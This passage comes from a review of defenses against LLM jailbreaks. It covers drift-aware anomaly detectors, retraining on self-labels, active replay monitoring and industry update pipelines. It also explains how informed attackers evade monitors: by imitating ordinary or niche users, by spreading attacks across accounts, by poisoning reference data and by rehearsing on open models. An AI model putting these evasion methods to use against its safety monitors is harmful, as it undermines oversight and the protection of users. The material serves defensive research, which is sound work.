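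For the main test, Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods and four open models, leaving out one method at a time. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched from a known method to the unseen one halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches, and SR-DKW, a cumulative detector, detected 64.8%. Both figures are uncertain because the test had only eleven methods. The 95% interval is 34% to 63% for Persist-3 and 49% to 79% for SR-DKW. Neither detector raised an alarm in any of the 1,835 streams that used a single known method throughout.

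SR-DKW keeps a running total, R, over the whole stream:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × (1 + λ(1 − 2p))

Here p is the largest p-value among the known methods, slightly increased to allow for limited calibration data, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the total by 1.9, while a p-value of 0.9 cuts it to a fifth. A long run of slightly low p-values can therefore raise an alarm even if no ten of them would alone. Limiting SR-DKW to the latest 10 prompts reduced detection from 64.8% to 37.7%.

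A detector with a long memory also accumulates chance evidence, which can cause false alarms. In a follow-up test, Qian and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and used streams of 1,000 prompts from one known method instead of 40. SR-DKW's false-alarm rate rose from zero to 14.8%, and Persist-3's rose from 0.05% to 1.0%. An operator who uses SR-DKW has to calibrate it on streams as long as those it will monitor, or reset it regularly.

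Both detectors depend on how far the new method is from the nearest known one. Across the eleven methods, that distance had a correlation of 0.98 with Persist-3's detection rate, as expected, since Persist-3 uses the same distances to decide. Mixing in known attacks can also make a new one harder to detect. When the researchers alternated an unseen method with known ones, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the unseen method's segments when each lasted 12 prompts, but in only 8% when each lasted three.

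### Adding a stream monitor to a guard

Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2 through two existing defenses, MTK and Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Once a stream monitor raised an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in that stream, for example by sending it to a stricter review. The table shows the average share of 1,729 successful attacks that each system intercepted over 50 experiments, assuming that escalation always prevents the harmful response.

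| Guard | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points came from escalating an extra 8% to 16% of the prompts in these streams. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that extra escalation can only add interceptions. The gains therefore do not show that the monitors selected the right prompts to escalate.

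A rough calculation suggests that the monitors did no better than escalating passed prompts at random. Out of 29,200 prompts, MTK passed 1,047 successful attacks and Prompt Guard 2 passed 1,228. If the guards flagged the same share of prompts here as in streams of known methods (62% for MTK and 31% for Prompt Guard 2), random escalation would have intercepted about 9 successful attacks per 100 escalations for MTK and 6 for Prompt Guard 2. The monitors intercepted between 7 and 8 for MTK and between 5 and 6 for Prompt Guard 2.

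The most important limit is that these streams contained only attack prompts. A false alarm here means mistaking a known attack for a new one, and the results do not include a false-positive rate for ordinary users. Harmless conversation would probably look unlike every known attack method, so Persist-3 could raise an alarm on it immediately. An operator would first have to filter the attacks out of live traffic, and unseen attacks are the ones the filter would be most likely to miss. Persist-3 seems better suited to a security team that already collects suspected jailbreaks and wants to know when a new method appears among them.

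### First successes, separate accounts and guilty requests

Any test that needs several requests may act too late. When Persist-3 detected an unseen method in the short streams, it took about nine of the new prompts on average, and SR-DKW took about twelve. That may be soon enough to interrupt an automated search with hundreds of attempts, but not to stop an attacker who arrives with a working jailbreak and needs only one answer. An operator can hold back the response until a batch is complete, but few users would wait for another 900 prompts to arrive from other users.

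Attackers can also use more than one account. Isak and Dressman assume that they don't, and leave linking accounts, for example by shared internet addresses, to future work. If 25 accounts send one attack each, no account has a history of attacks to combine, and pooling all accounts dilutes the attacks again. A single company may also see only part of an attacker's activity. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, warns that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different AI models at different stages.

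An alarm about a batch doesn't identify which requests caused it. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of tests for changes in data, treats finding the responsible examples as a separate goal from detecting the change. Tests such as SparKer help by scoring each item in the batch. In an experiment with photographs, Grosso and colleagues chose a threshold that selected 92.5% of the anomalous images and 1.1% of the ordinary ones. If 2% of a batch were anomalous, about 63% of the selected items would be anomalies. That is a good shortlist for a reviewer, but an operator who blocked every account on it would be wrong more than a third of the time.

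## Keeping detectors current as attacks and ordinary use change

A reviewer can confirm which requests on such a shortlist are attacks and use them to update the operator's detectors. Detectors need regular updates because attacks and ordinary use both change over time, which is called concept drift. Attackers share new exploits and abandon those that stop working, while ordinary users find new uses for a chatbot and its developer adds features.

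Changes in attacks hurt learned filters most, because these filters are trained on past attacks. An anomaly detector fitted only to harmless data avoids this problem, but its description of ordinary use can still go out of date, and it raises false alarms when harmless users start doing something different. Attacks and ordinary use can also change at the same time. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on network attacks, adds that attackers choose when to change, so a defender who waits to measure drift before responding always responds late.

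### A new feature overnight

Suppose a developer lets users attach spreadsheets to a chatbot, and the next day the share of harmless requests that include a long table of numbers rises from almost none to one in ten. The anomaly scores of older kinds of harmless request follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Spreadsheet requests average 2.5 and attacks average 3, with the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the older kinds of request, 75% of attacks and 57% of spreadsheet requests. Even though the attacks haven't changed, the overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.6%.

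The quickest repair is to raise the threshold until the detector again flags 1% of harmless requests. That threshold is about 3.8, and it cuts recall from 75% to 21%. Almost all the remaining false alarms are still spreadsheet requests. The operator could instead refit the detector with spreadsheet requests among its harmless examples. A few may be enough, as the 20 Swahili conversations in MOOD suggest, but the detector would then be less likely to flag an attack inside a spreadsheet. The developer knows the launch date and can collect examples beforehand, but other changes in use, such as thousands of users taking up a new hobby, come without notice.

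Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how changing the mix of harmless prompts affects a monitor that tracks a learned filter's scores. The monitor compares the latest scores with a fixed reference sample. For every possible score, it computes the share of each sample at or below that score and raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate was 4.3% on prompts like those in the reference and 23.4% on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed prompts lowered the 23.4% rate to 2.6%.

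This monitor is more likely to detect a popular new feature than an attack. In one of Leong's simulations, the new prompts had to make up 20% of the stream before the monitor detected them in at least 80% of runs. A new feature could reach that share within days, but attacks on a busy service probably never would.

### What malware researchers learned about time

Malware classifiers face the same problem because new families of malware keep appearing. In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) proposed comparing the programs a classifier processes in use with those in its training data, to detect when a classifier is becoming outdated before it makes many mistakes. This uses anomaly detection to decide when to retrain the classifier instead of which programs to block.

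Many published tests hid how quickly malware classifiers lose accuracy. Researchers often shuffled programs from several years before splitting them into training and test sets, so the training data included later relatives of the malware in the test. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared this practice with a realistic test on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Two well-known classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 on shuffled data, but only 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years.

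Another mistake was to collect malware from one period and harmless apps from another. A classifier can then score well by recognising an app's age, for example from its use of newer Android functions. Jailbreak researchers risk the same problem if they combine attacks from 2023 with more recent harmless prompts.

Pendlebury and colleagues also compared ways to slow the decline. The table shows the results for the better of the two classifiers, averaged over the two test years.

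| Strategy | Apps for people to examine | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.58 |
| Set aside uncertain apps | 10,283 | 0.72 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% each month and retrain | 709 | 0.71 |
| Label the most uncertain 10% each month and retrain | 7,189 | 0.80 |
| Label every app and retrain | 71,988 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the benefit of labelling them all. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day. At that rate, 709 apps would take about nine days and the 10,283 uncertain ones about 129. Setting apps aside using a rule from Transcend lowered the other classifier's score from 0.32 to 0.28.

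Operators who label only the items a filter is uncertain about can miss new attacks, because the filter may score a new kind of jailbreak as clearly harmless. An anomaly detector might still flag it for labelling.

Drift can also be hard to see in the usual measures. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test of a malware classifier trained on three months of data, with a threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate. In later months, its AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but its false-positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. If a jailbreak detector caught 70% of attacks and one request in 10,000 was an attack, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.62% would cut precision from 6.5% to 1.1%. In the malware test, families absent from training also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of malware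 from these families, compared with 97% to 99% from known families.

### A jailbreak detector that retrains on its own labels

Piet and colleagues tested drift on a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

The researchers simulated 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, using archived copies of the site that show each exploit's votes over time. For each day, they drew ten exploits at random. On average, half the draws imitated novices, who choose an exploit in proportion to its votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. The researchers paired each draw with its own harmful question. Most of the other jailbreaks came from internet forums, and the researchers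 relabelled these because many of the original labels were wrong.

Researchers trained a detector on the first month of data, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers compared it with two detectors that they retrained every week. People labelled all the new data for one of these. The other labelled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers treated those labels as correct when training its next version.

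| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels cut its miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a 0.1% false positive rate, with no human labels after the first month.

A detector can learn from its own answers. In the simple filter described earlier, a training example moves a feature's weight in proportion to y − p, where y is the label and p is the filter's estimate of the probability of harm. Suppose a known exploit gets a new opening paragraph but still scores 0.9. The filter labels it harmful, so retraining raises the weights of its features, including those of the new paragraph, in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The filter is then more likely to catch next month's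 version, which may keep the new paragraph and drop something older.

Now suppose an entirely new attack scores 0.05. The filter labels it harmless, and retraining moves the weights by −0.05, which makes the same attack slightly less likely to be caught. A correct label from a person would have moved them by +0.95. Retraining a detector on its own labels can therefore help it follow gradual change, but can make it worse when attacks change suddenly.

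The method also depended on having enough human labels at the start. When people labelled only the first week instead of the first month, weekly self-labelling gave 97.3% recall at 0.3% false positives, compared with 99.8% for human labels. Retraining every two months gave 95.5%, the same as never retraining. At 1% false positives, the self-labelling detector that started from one week of labels had slightly lower recall (97.5%) than one that was never retrained (98.0%), though the researchers ran this comparison only once.

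Using only the most uncertain half of the prompts also removed the benefit, reducing recall at 1% false positives from 99.8% to 97.8%. In the malware tests, uncertain examples were the most useful because people labelled them. They are a poor choice when the detector labels them itself, because they are the ones it is most likely to mislabel.

The slow drift in this dataset partly reflects how the researchers built it. The simulated jailbreaks reuse 76 exploits, fewer than two new ones a week on average, and a detector that has learned an exploit can recognise it when it is paired with a different question. The dataset also leaves out automated attacks, attacks that take several messages, and jailbreaks written for a single purpose. The researchers discarded the harmless forum prompts, mostly about role-play and world-building, because they did not represent ordinary use, but those prompts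 might have caused the most false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is only about 18 of the harmless queries from the nine test months, so the exact recall at that rate depends on very few prompts.

### Testing what a suspected jailbreak unlocks

Piet and colleagues expected self-labelling to fail on a completely new attack, so they built a second system, called active monitoring. This is the replay of suspected jailbreaks mentioned earlier, and it has three steps:

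1. OpenAI's moderation tool checks the model's response to the original prompt. The process stops here unless the response is harmful.
2. A language model separates the exploit from the harmful question and puts a placeholder where the question was.
3. The system replaces the placeholder with ten other harmful questions in turn, each about a different type of harm, and sends the results to Mistral 7B, an open model. If the responses contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

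The system counts types of harm because a model sometimes answers the original question again instead of the new one, especially if the prompt is long. All ten responses may then be harmful, but they contain only one type of harm, so the prompt does not count as a universal jailbreak.

At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful response. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including those that failed. On the same dataset and at the same false-positive rate, the retrained detector missed only 0.2% of attempts. The paper's introduction once gives 4.1% as the true-positive rate, but the abstract and results table show that it is the miss rate.

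The result differed for two automated attacks that neither system had seen. The last two columns show recall on the prompts that led to a harmful response.

| Unseen attack | Prompts that drew a harmful response | Active monitoring | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| Suffix attack | 74% | 79% | 14% |

This is strong evidence that a second system can catch new attacks that a learned filter misses, but active monitoring is not an anomaly detector. It contains no description of ordinary use, so it would not raise false alarms just because spreadsheets started to appear. It needs a tool that can recognise harmful responses and a test model that the exploit also works on. Most of its misses on the two new attacks happened because the language model in step 2 could not separate the exploit from the question when part of the prompt was gibberish.

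Active monitoring also acts too late to stop the first success, because it starts only after the model has given a harmful response. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, who could add confirmed attacks to the examples used for retraining the detector. They report that it would have caught 75% of the successful jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed on the main dataset. The published percentages fit a total of seven misses, four of them successful, so the 75% is probably three jailbreaks out of four. Adding active monitoring raised the combined false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

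### AdaptiveGuard's detector and its updates

AdaptiveGuard, from Yang and colleagues, uses an anomaly detector to choose new training data for its filter. The small filter is built on GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters, and the detector works from the filter's activations. When the detector flags a prompt as unfamiliar, AdaptiveGuard retrains a small part of the filter on it.

Yang and colleagues trained the filter on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in plain language, all shorter than 100 characters. They also used 17,176 jailbreaks as auxiliary examples. These did not teach the filter which prompts were safe. They taught it to give ordinary prompts and jailbreaks different energy scores:

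E = −T log(e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the filter's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe", and T is a temperature. When T is 1, raw scores of 5 and 0 give an energy of about −5, while two scores of 0 give about −0.7. Training lowers the energy of ordinary prompts, safe or unsafe, and raises the energy of jailbreaks, so the filter learns to give jailbreaks low raw scores for both labels.

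After training, the detector uses Mahalanobis distance instead of energy. It measures how far a prompt's activations are from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt, and keeps the smaller distance. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

The test had 1,050 jailbreaks, made with ten methods, and 954 plain-language prompts. Yang and colleagues report 95.5% recall and 96.8% precision, but they also say the detector correctly flagged 992 jailbreaks, which would be 94.5% recall. With either recall figure, that precision means about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the plain-language prompts. But only 314 of those prompts were safe, and the other 640 were unsafe. The detector could therefore have flagged anywhere from none to 10.5% of the safe prompts, depending on how many of the false alarms were on them.

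More than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, which explains the high precision. The test also lacked harmless encoded text and harmless role-play. Long harmless prompts might look unfamiliar to a detector fitted to prompts under 100 characters. The result is weaker evidence about unseen attacks than it appears, because the auxiliary jailbreaks may have included versions of well-known exploits that were also in the test, such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which tells the model to play a character without rules.

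To test the updates, Yang and colleagues held back 50 prompts from each attack method and trained the filter on the rest, one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best recall on the held-back prompts after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. For the hardest method, AdaptiveGuard needed up to 38 updates. Its F1 score on plain-language prompts stayed at about 0.85.

The filter learned a new attack from two examples, but it may have learned only to block the attack's format, which would not lower its score on plain language. The researchers also used only the 992 jailbreaks that the detector had flagged correctly and labelled them all unsafe, so the filter never had to learn from the detector's false alarms.

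### Who labels the anomalies

In live traffic, most of what AdaptiveGuard flagged would be false alarms. If a million requests included 100 jailbreaks, it would flag about 95 of them, along with about 35,000 harmless requests. If it labelled all of these unsafe and trained on them, the filter would learn to block spreadsheet requests soon after the spreadsheet feature appeared. A person or another system has to separate the jailbreaks from the harmless requests before training.

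*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the filter of the Chinese security company Sangfor since April 2026. The system measures how far each conversation's meaning is from the ten most similar examples in the filter's training data, and keeps the conversations that are farther away than 99% of the training examples are from one another. It then groups the kept conversations by similarity. When a group reaches 30 conversations, the system sends it to Sangfor's security staff, who decide whether it represents a new type of harm, a harmless change in use, or noise.

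Grouping saves a lot of labelling, because one decision covers at least 30 conversations. A new feature would probably produce a large group that staff could dismiss quickly. But a harmful request made by only a few people never forms a group large enough to review.

This anomaly detector looks for new harmful subjects. Sangfor relies on staff to find new kinds of jailbreak, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of such varied attacks unreliable. The staff collect examples from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Ming and colleagues say that even new subjects are found mainly through customer reports.

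In Sangfor's system, after staff confirm a problem, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples for retraining. The harmless examples use the same disguise or discuss the same subject as the harmful ones, so the filter can't learn to simply block a format. In the company's own test, the original filter flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts. Retraining on role-play examples cut that to 1.7%, while recall stayed at about 97%. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats and failed on an attack in a less common language.

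Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on six of these threats. Its detector responded to four of them, including all three jailbreak techniques. It flagged nothing on the other two, which were kinds of misinformation in ordinary wording, so the filter was never updated for them. AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores on those two were 0.19 and 0.70, compared with 0.99 for Sangfor's final filter. The score comparison favours Sangfor's system, because Sangfor chose threats that its own filter had missed and trained specifically on them.

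### When harmful traffic becomes part of normal

Updating an anomaly detector also requires deciding which recent requests count as ordinary. If the operator uses all of them, the new training data include attacks. If the operator leaves out everything the old detector flagged, the data still include the attacks that detector missed, and they lack many of the harmless requests the updated detector most needs to be trained on. In the spreadsheet example, leaving out flagged requests would discard 57% of spreadsheet requests and keep 25% of attacks.

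A few attacks among thousands of harmless requests hardly change an average, but they matter more to a detector that compares each request with its nearest neighbours, because a few near-copies can make the next attack of the same kind look familiar. If a missed attack stays in the data and helps similar ones pass, the risk grows with each update. Attackers might also try to cause this deliberately.

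Leong's monitor avoids the problem by never changing its reference sample, but it then keeps raising alarms after a lasting, harmless change. For long-term use, Leong recommends a reference that moves forward with the traffic, but that would also absorb an attack that grows slowly enough. Sangfor keeps human confirmation partly to make the training data harder for attackers to corrupt. It also trains each new filter from the same base model rather than the previous version, so that staff can discard a bad update completely. The system releases a new filter only if its F1 score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. That check can detect lost recall on a known attack, but it can't detect that the filter has learned to accept an attack nobody has identified.

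## Attackers who imitate ordinary use

Most published tests use attacks that weren't designed to evade an anomaly detector. An attacker who knows that the operator flags unusual requests can try to make the attack look ordinary. How many of these attacks the detector still catches depends on how closely they can resemble harmless use and still work.

### A limit on every detector

Statisticians measure how far apart two populations are with total variation distance. For each thing x that a detector might observe, take the difference between its share of attacks and its share of harmless requests, ignoring the sign. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

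TV = ½ × sum over x of |p(x | attack) − p(x | harmless)|

*A Finite Block Length Achievability Bound for Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2018), a paper on hiding transmissions from an observer, gives the same definition for continuous measurements, with an integral instead of a sum. The distance is 0 if attacks and harmless requests have the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap. In this invented example, a detector observes only the kind of prompt:

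| Kind of prompt | Share of harmless prompts | Share of attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Code | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Role-play | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so the distance is 0.2. A detector that flags all role-play has a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 10%, which are 20 points apart. No other rule based on the kind of prompt can do better than 20 points, because flagging anything else adds more false positives than recall. The same reasoning gives a general limit, which *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies to monitors of AI agents:

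recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV

At a total variation (TV) distance of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is therefore at most 21%. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) gives the equivalent bound on errors, which is that the share of attacks missed plus the false-positive rate is at least 1 − TV, or 80% in this example.

Actual recall can be far below the limit. In the table, a detector restricted to 1% false positives can flag only one role-play prompt in ten, so its recall is 3%. It could reach 21% if the difference were concentrated in something rare. For example, if 21% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts contained gibberish and the two groups were otherwise alike, the distance would still be 0.2, but flagging all gibberish would catch 21% of attacks.

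Nobody knows the distance for real traffic, but a detector's results give a lower bound. The best monitor in MOOD caught 70% of jailbreaks at 1% false positives, so the distance between those jailbreaks and the benchmark's familiar safe conversations is at least 0.69. An attacker can reduce that distance by writing new jailbreaks.

A detector's failure doesn't prove that the distance is small. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the chance-level results on hh-rlhf to overlap between its safe and harmful responses, whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means they point in the same direction). But two responses that differ by one important word can have very similar embeddings, and a detector that uses a different representation might still separate them.

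### Imitating one group of users

An attacker can imitate a small group of users rather than the average user. If toxicologists send 0.5% of harmless requests and an attacker imitates them perfectly, the distance between the attacks and harmless traffic as a whole is still 0.995. The operator can catch every attack by flagging all toxicology requests, with an overall false-positive rate of only 0.5%, but this stops every toxicologist. If the operator flags no more than 1% of toxicologists' requests, it also catches no more than 1% of these attacks.

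*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that if a university wants a false-positive rate below 1% for every student, the share of AI-written essays its software can catch is limited by the distance between AI-written text and the writing of the student who comes closest to it. At a distance of 0.05, the software can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. A detector can have a low average false-positive rate and still work by wrongly flagging many essays from one group of students.

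### What the detector observes

The limit depends on what the detector observes, so a detector that observes something else may have a higher limit. Feng and colleagues built three of MOOD's test sets from the same source of prompts as the training data and changed only the responses. A detector that read only the prompts did little better than random flagging on these sets. On Gemma 2 9B, the full monitor, which also read the responses, caught more than half of the failures in each set. But these were failures by the assistant, and a harmful response to a jailbreak might look less unusual.

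Activations can help because they may preserve differences in meaning that perplexity or a general text encoder discards. But the model computes them from the prompt, so they contain no information that the prompt lacks. If a poisoner and a toxicologist send identical text in the same context, neither the activations nor the response can reveal who sent it. The operator would need other information, such as the account's history or proof of the user's profession.

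### What intrusion detection learned about imitation

Researchers in intrusion detection call these attempts mimicry attacks. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* credits Wagner with using them to expose the weakness of stide, a detector that looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls. The paper concludes that stide is unsuitable for detecting mimicry in such sequences. But every set of intrusions it tested contained many unfamiliar sequences, and the paper predicts that having to hide them all would discourage many attempts.

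Later designers of anomaly detectors also treated imitation as a general weakness. *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (2014) describes a detector that uses measurements from a computer's processor, and warns that a sophisticated attacker with enough information could make malware resemble normal programs. In its tests, adding harmless filler to malicious code made the code look more normal up to a point, but adding more filler beyond that made it look less normal.

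Some recent detectors track how programs, files and network connections affect one another. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports that imitation worked very well against several earlier detectors of this kind but hardly affected its own, which learns what behaviour is normal for each identity. Harmless activity added as cover can make an attack more suspicious if it is unusual for the program that appears to be doing it. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) tested a detector that uses a language model. Adding 4,000 fake events reduced its correct detections from 15 to 14 and raised its false alarms from 0 to 3.

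These results are encouraging, but both tests used existing software for imitation attacks. An attacker who knew that ProvAgent checked identities might imitate activity that suited the identity. A detector can also avoid the problem by not relying on anomalies. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) found that imitation had no effect on its rule-based detector, while a detector based on a neural network only partly resisted it.

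Checking identity could help a chatbot's operator too. Uploading an X-ray is ordinary for a radiologist but unusual for most other users, so an attacker would have to imitate a particular kind of user consistently. But the operator would have no history to compare a new account's requests against.

Imitation may also be easier in language than in software, because people can ask the same question in many ways, while malware has to carry out certain operations however its author disguises them.

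### Which studies tested an informed attacker

An informed attacker knows how a detector works and designs attacks to get past it. Most studies of jailbreak detectors used attacks that other people had designed for other purposes:

| Study | Main attacks tested | Aimed at the detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Jailbreaks from websites and forums | No |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Twelve families of published jailbreaks | No |
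| Feng and colleagues | Jailbreaks from published collections and methods | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Ten published methods | No |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Public benchmarks and HILL | No |
| Hua and colleagues | Public collections | No |
| *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* | Ten published methods, plus attacks designed to evade MTK | Yes, in a separate test |

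Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector or doesn't adapt to it. They focus on jailbreaks that people write by hand, because automated attacks are rarer, more expensive and require more expertise. That reasonably describes casual users in 2023, but it leaves out the most determined attackers. Tehabsim and colleagues also exclude informed attackers, because they wanted to know whether detectors already had gaps against public attacks. They found that detectors did, and they cite earlier work showing that informed attackers can evade activation monitors.

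Some of the uninformed attacks imitate harmless use. HILL, for example, uses student-like questions, but its designers were trying to get past a model's refusals, not T3. The gradual conversations that RCS missed until it had examples also begin like ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, count their test attacks as out-of-distribution because the attacks depart from natural language, so their results provide little evidence about imitation.

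In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) group safe prompts by their activations and measure how far a new prompt is from the nearest group. One version of the method had an AUROC of 0.937 on Llama 3 8B without learning from harmful prompts. They do not claim that the method would withstand an informed attacker, and they call a robust defense an open problem.

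The detector based on output probabilities, described earlier, fell to about chance against an informed attacker. MTK did much better. Its developers gave the attacker full access to the protected model and the detector, then multiplied the share of attacks that jailbroke the model by the share that the detector missed. This product averaged 0.74 against four earlier detectors that read a model's internals, but never exceeded 0.19 against MTK.

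In one test, 38% of attacks jailbroke the model and MTK missed 48% of attacks. If the two outcomes were independent, 18% of attacks (0.38 × 0.48) did both. If MTK missed every attack that worked, the figure would be 38%. The attacker could not optimise against MTK's score directly and had to use approximations, so an attacker with a better approximation might succeed more often.

The comparison doesn't show that anomaly detectors withstand informed attackers better than learned filters. None of the four earlier detectors was an anomaly detector fitted to harmless prompts, and MTK relies partly on harmful prompts. The detection threshold also allowed 5% false positives, a high rate for a detector that blocks requests.

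Results are worse in image recognition. *TriScore* (2026) tested an anomaly detector against an informed attacker who altered images. At a 5% false-positive rate, between 86% and 99% of the images were misclassified and escaped detection, depending on the model. The same attack might be harder against a chatbot, because text can't be changed in steps as small as images can.

In Anthropic's trials of its learned filters, described earlier, attackers by contrast lacked full access to the filters but could change an attack after each failure. None of the tests in the table was a comparable public trial of an anomaly detector.

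### What imitation costs the attacker

Making a jailbreak look ordinary may make it less effective. MTK's developers tried three versions of their informed attack and varied how much weight each gave to evasion. In the first version, raising the weight from its lowest to its highest setting cut MTK's recall from 80% to 29%, but the share of attacks that jailbroke the model also fell, from 62% to 21%. The second version almost stopped producing working jailbreaks. But in the third, the share that worked fell only from 72% to 57%.

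An attacker needs to find only one good balance between evading detection and making the attack work. In the TriScore test, too much emphasis on evasion cut the attacker's success rate to between 15% and 24%, but the best balance still achieved 86% to 99%. A successful disguise also doesn't have to make the answers much worse, as the attack on Anthropic's biology classifier showed.

Imitation can also take more computation. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) report that the best-informed attack on their Mahalanobis-based detector succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Whether this deters attackers depends partly on whether they can reuse the result. Piet and colleagues point out that people can share a universal jailbreak, while one written for a single request takes more work per use. If imitation forces attackers to write a different cover story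 for every question, the detector makes misuse more laborious even if it misses many individual attacks. However, attackers need little disguise for a harmful request that already resembles someone's everyday work.

### Satisfying several monitors

An attacker may have to get past several monitors with one request. If three monitors each miss 30% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 2.7% of attacks get past all three, but if they miss the same attacks, 30% still do. An informed attacker will look for weaknesses that the monitors share, so results on published attacks may make the combined monitors look safer than they are.

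*TriScore* reports that images designed to evade its detector also evaded five other standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attacker had not targeted them. All of these detectors relied on the same image classifier. Monitors that observe different things, such as the prompt, the response and the account's history, should be harder to evade at the same time. Adding an observation never reduces the total variation distance that limits detection, and it increases that distance if it reveals a difference the other observations miss. The operator still has to keep the combined false-positive rate low.

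### Repeated attempts

Attackers often need many attempts to find a jailbreak that works, and each attempt gives the operator more evidence. If single requests are at distance d from harmless ones and are independent, the distance for n requests together is at most

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 0.2 and n = 10, this is 0.89. At a 1% false-positive rate for accounts, the upper limit on recall therefore rises from 21% for one request to about 90% for ten. With much closer imitation, at d = 0.01, ten requests raise the limit only to about 11%. A real detector's recall may be far below these limits.

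*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* cites repeated automated attacks that evade even the strongest checks on single requests as a reason to monitor batches. Batch monitoring works best when attackers must experiment on the operator's own service. An attacker with a copy of the model and the detector, like MTK's informed attacker, can experiment without sending the operator any requests. Attackers on a closed service usually have no such copy, but they can practise on an open model and hope that the jailbreak also works on the closed one. If it does, the operator may see only the finished request.
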